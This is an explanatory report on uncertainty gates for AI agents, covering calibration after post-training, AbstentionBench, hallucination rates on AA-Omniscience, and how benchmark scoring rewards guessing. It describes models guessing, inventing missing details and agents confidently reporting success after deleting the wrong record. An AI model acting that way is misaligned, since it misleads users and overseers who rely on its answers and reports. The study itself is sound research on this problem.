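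The argument for the gate seems stronger than the argument against it in familiar kinds of bad weather, but weaker in unfamiliar situations. Much then depends on whether a company adds the gate to its existing precautions or replaces some of them with it. Suppose a fleet has 10 dangerous perception failures in every 1,000 hours of driving in fog, each of which would cause a violation, and the gate prevents 73% of those violations, the share in Miao and colleagues' simulation. That leaves 2.7 violations per 1,000 hours, but if the company trusts the gate enough to drive four times as many hours in fog, there will be 10.8.

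## How well language models' uncertainty holds up on unfamiliar tasks

Researchers can measure how well a detector works in fog by training it on clear pictures and testing it on foggy ones. An equivalent test is harder to build for a leading language model, because its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text and does not publish a list of it. An outsider often cannot tell whether a question is new to the model or appeared many times in the training data with its answer.

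A gate's designers know which data they used to set its threshold. If a company used 500 of its own tasks, for example, it can check whether this month's tasks resemble them. That comparison can show that the work has changed, but not whether the model has the knowledge the new work requires.

### What can be unfamiliar

For the database agent, a distribution shift could take any of these forms:

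| What has changed | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | A question about insolvency law in a small country | Search, or say that it doesn't know |
| The facts | The refund policy changed after the training data ended | Look up the current policy |
| Whether an answer exists | "Why did this customer leave?", when nobody recorded a reason | Say that the records don't show it |
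| How complete the request is | "Delete the old account", when there are two | Ask |
| The tools | A new search function also returns deleted accounts | Check what the results mean |
| The model | The provider replaces it with a new version | Nothing, but the company should recheck the gate |

In the last row, the tasks stay the same, but further training changes how the model's confidence relates to its errors. The weather tests of driving systems have no close equivalent.

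### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In *post-training*, developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems, using example answers, human preferences and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI compared the probability the model assigned to each answer letter on multiple-choice questions with how often that letter was correct. The expected calibration error rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after reinforcement learning.

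Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reprint this comparison and explain why pretraining tends to produce good calibration. Suppose answer A is correct in 70% of similar questions, but the model gives it a probability of 0.9. Its average loss, the negative log-likelihood, is then

−0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.76

With a probability of 0.7, the loss would be 0.61, the lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes the model towards the true frequency.

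Reinforcement learning can lack this correction. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, a model that chooses A with probability q earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average. This is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model towards always choosing A. Its token probabilities then no longer show that A is wrong 30% of the time.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and the test covered only multiple-choice questions. It also measured calibration, not discrimination. If reinforcement learning raised every confidence score but kept their order, a designer could repair the gate by choosing a new threshold. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test on today's leading models because they often lack access to the token probabilities. Newer figures for stated confidence, such as those for Gemini 3.1 Pro on HotpotQA, were measured only after post-training, so they do not isolate its effect.

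Kalai and colleagues prove that even a well-calibrated pretrained model must make some false statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Its error rate should be at least roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how many remain unseen.

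An uncertainty gate can catch errors about facts that were missing from a model's training data. A calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday would give each date a probability of about 1/365, so repeated samples would produce different dates. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A gate that measured agreement between the samples would have caught the error, even though the model did not abstain.

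### Questions without a definite answer

Any model should abstain on some questions, however much it has learned. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones for comparison. In one unanswerable question, a dog owner says that the vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

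The benchmark covers six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the answer may have changed since training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the background lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. The researchers created some of the mathematics and science questions by taking ordinary problems and deleting everything before the final question. A model could abstain by saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing.

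A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels in 88% of a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. When the models did abstain, they were usually right to do so. As a gate for fallback, they would therefore miss many triggers but raise few false alarms.

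Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion. More accurate models were not reliably better either. Models that solved more of the complete mathematics problems also abstained more often when information was missing, but on questions whose answers had changed since training, the more accurate models abstained less, possibly because a model with more knowledge also has more outdated answers to give.

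Repeated sampling is also unlikely to reveal outdated facts. A model that learned last year's refund policy will probably repeat it in every sample, whereas the samples disagreed about the unknown birthday. Whether sampling can detect an error therefore depends on the kind of shift.

### The effect of reasoning training

A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models they were built from. Each pair shares the same pretraining, so the comparison isolates the effect of the additional training. The reasoning models solved more problems but abstained 24% less on average. The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had emphasised.

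When the researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy increased, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models often invented the missing information and then solved the completed problem.

The models' reasoning text contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. A gate could also use this text, but doing so reduced precision in the study, especially for a model trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models contain internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. These findings suggest that some failures occur when a model turns its uncertainty estimate into an answer, so a better estimate alone would not fix them.

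Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model, after each stage of post-training to see how that stage affected abstention. Training on example answers and on human preferences improved abstention in most situations. However, on questions whose background omitted a necessary detail, abstention fell sharply after training on example answers, perhaps because those examples included few such questions. The final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention overall. This evidence on post-training is newer than the GPT-4 report, but it concerns abstention, and a model can abstain less without becoming less calibrated.

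A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. In Bonagiri and colleagues' experiment with quitting, a strict instruction also made most agents safer. Some failures to abstain therefore come from how the model interprets its task. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

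All these results come from superseded models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3, so the 24% figure should not be applied to current models. The clearest evidence about reasoning comes from two fine-tuned open models, while changing the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The mechanism could still matter, because training that rewards only correct answers does not reward a model for indicating that a question has no answer.

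### How often current models guess

The best evidence for current models comes from hard factual questions. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, originally had 6,000 questions from business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. In October 2026, the company released a new version without the questions that had become too easy.

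Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the *hallucination rate* as the share of questions the model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer:

rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If it gets 236 of the other 400 wrong and declines to answer the remaining 164, its rate is 236/400, or 59%. If it gets only 16 wrong and declines 384, the rate is 4%. These were also the extremes among the following models in autumn 2026:

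| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figures for Claude and for Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Companies define their settings differently, so "high" for one model does not necessarily mean less reasoning than "max" for another.

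Carbon guessed more at high effort than at medium, which resembles the effect of longer reasoning in AbstentionBench. But Argon's guessing rate was only 4% at its highest effort setting, so a model can reason at length and still abstain often, at least on factual questions.

Some of the questions are public, so developers could have trained on them. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. This is good evidence that exposure to the public questions did not distort the results much.

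The hallucination rate measures how readily a model abstains, not whether its stated confidence is accurate, so a model can have a low rate and still be poorly calibrated. A model that answers every question has a rate of 100%, but if it attaches an accurate probability to each answer, a gate could use those probabilities to stop the doubtful ones. Another model might decline 96% of the questions it cannot answer and answer the rest wrongly with 99% confidence. Its rate would be 4%, but a gate based on stated confidence would let all of those errors through.

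The hallucination rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scores 8%, and a model that always declined to answer would score 0%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. OpenAI has since replaced that model.

Claude Fable 5.2's results show why the hallucination rate needs to be read together with accuracy. At max effort, the model answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, it answers about 12% wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, would then be about 12/21, or 57%, almost as high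 as GPT-6.2 Astra's. Yet about 87% of the answers it gives would be correct.

Whether this is preferable to a more cautious model depends on the cost of an error. Compare Fable's estimated results with those of an invented cautious model:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Other responses | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, estimated | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Invented cautious model | 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% |

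Fable gives 39 more correct answers than the cautious model and 6 more wrong ones. It is better if a wrong answer does less than 6.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For an agent whose wrong answers lead to deleted records, the cautious model might be better, unless a separate gate can catch Fable's errors.

Models have improved on this kind of test. When the benchmark first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models had a net score only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. Fable's score of 67 comes from a harder set of questions.

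The rate can also change sharply when a company switches models. On the earlier set of questions, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In a harness that relied on the model to abstain, this change would greatly alter how many guesses reached the tools. The 51% cannot be compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, because the questions changed in between.

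### Why guessing pays

The incentive to guess may come partly from benchmarks, most of which give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because developers optimise their models for such scores.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. A coding agent that stops to ask about an ambiguous requirement gets the same zero there as one that submits a broken repair.

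Kalai and colleagues propose stating a *confidence target* t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

t / (1 − t)

points. A model with probability p of being right gains on average by answering only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam, because the model should abstain whenever its chance of error exceeds 10%.

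Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Usual score | Score with a target of 0.5 | Score with a target of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses | 64 | 36 | 64 | 28 | −260 |

The usual scoring ranks the guessing model first despite its 36 wrong answers. Some school and university entrance exams deduct points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence target so that models can adjust to it. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious model outscores one that guesses more.

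They propose changing the established benchmarks. They argue that adding another hallucination test would have little effect while most influential scores still reward guessing. AA-Omniscience is a partial test of this idea, since its net score penalizes wrong answers as a confidence target of 0.5 would, and the score counts towards Artificial Analysis' overall index. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's high position in the index partly to fewer hallucinations, so abstaining can now improve a prominent ranking. But GPT-6.2 Astra came second in the index with a hallucination rate of 59%, so a model can still do very well while guessing often.

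Other researchers accept the argument about scoring but see additional causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the human preferences used in post-training. People often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a model trained on their ratings can learn the same bias. Changing how benchmarks are scored would not remove this bias. However, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences reduces some hallucinations, such as common misconceptions, so its overall effect is unclear.

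Researchers also disagree about whether hallucinations are avoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucinations by saying "I don't know" to everything else. Taken literally, the two results use different definitions, since Xu and colleagues require the output to match the true answer, whereas Kalai and colleagues also accept an abstention. The definition used by Kalai and colleagues fits a gate better because the purpose of a gate is to abstain.

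The argument about incentives may apply even more directly to training than to benchmarks. The last stage of Tülu 3's training rewarded correct answers, and the model abstained less often afterwards. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite answers also explain the behaviour of reasoning models. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same model, one with ordinary rewards and one with confidence targets, and comparing how often each abstains on new kinds of questions.

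### Whether an estimator works on new tasks

Instead of relying on the model to abstain, a company can use a separate uncertainty estimator, but that may also fail on unfamiliar work. Probes are especially vulnerable because they learn from labelled examples. A probe trained on geography questions might learn features of difficult geography questions that don't help it identify difficult legal ones.

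In an early test in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before proposing an answer. The predictions partly carried over to other tasks, but their calibration suffered. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues found that probes trained to predict semantic entropy transferred better to new datasets than probes trained to predict correctness directly. One plausible reason is that disagreement between answers, which semantic entropy measures, means much the same thing in every subject, while the signs of a correct answer vary.

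Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples from the task. Farquhar and colleagues reported that it worked across several kinds of questions, but the threshold still has to fit the task. An entropy of 1 bit may be a strong warning if most questions have one short answer, but it may be normal when several different answers are acceptable. All three studies used models that newer ones have replaced, and they examined answers to questions, not an agent's actions.

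An agent's uncertainty signals can also be more reliable in one domain than in another. When Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, its stated confidence predicted success much better in telecommunications than in retail, although the agent succeeded on about half the tasks in both. If a company tested this signal in telecommunications and then deployed it in retail, the signal would lose more than half of its advantage over chance.

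A gate can also become less safe when its estimator transfers perfectly. Suppose it stops 80% of the tasks the agent would get wrong and 20% of those it would get right. If the agent fails more often on unfamiliar tasks, the results for 100 tasks change as follows:

| Tasks | Agent would fail | Failures let through | Successes let through | Failures among tasks let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
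| Familiar | 10 | 2 | 72 | 2.7% |
| Unfamiliar | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |

The estimator separates failures from successes equally well in both rows, but the failure rate among tasks the gate lets through is more than seven times as high in the second. A stable AUROC therefore does not justify keeping the same threshold. The company also has to know how often the agent fails on the new tasks, and it can learn this only by checking a sample of them, including some that the gate let through.

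### Agents' predictions of their own success

An agent could estimate its chance of success before it starts a task, while it works, or after it finishes. An estimate made before the start is the most useful for a gate, because the agent has not changed anything yet and the company can still give the task to someone else. But it is based on the least information, since the agent has not yet seen the records or tried the tools.

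Kadavath and colleagues had models predict, before answering, their chance of getting a single question right. The predicted chance rose, as it should, when the prompt contained relevant source material or a hint. Success on a task with fifty steps is harder to predict because it also depends on tools and people. Lin and colleagues point out that a model cannot measure this external uncertainty by introspection.

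An agent gains information during a task, but its predictions do not necessarily improve. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident at the first step and overconfident at the sixth. Oh and colleagues suggest that the growing record of earlier steps, which can include misleading tool results, inflates an agent's confidence. It may also be that the runs that last six steps are mostly difficult ones, and the agent does not lower its confidence enough to account for this. Giving an agent the same remaining problem with a short record and with a long one could help distinguish between these explanations.

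Inspecting the result after a task can show an agent that a program crashes or that a record it meant to delete is still there. Inspection is less likely to show the agent that it misunderstood the request. If two customers have the same name and the agent deleted the wrong customer's record, the database will show that the deletion succeeded, and the agent will report success with high confidence if it still misreads the request.

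A company can test all three predictions on its own work by holding back one type of task. For example, it could set the threshold using refunds and address changes, then have the agent predict its success on account deletions and attempt them in a copy of the database. Comparing the agent's predictions with the outcomes would show how the gate handles one kind of unfamiliar task without risking real customers' records. A random split of the tasks would not show this, because every type of task would appear in both halves.
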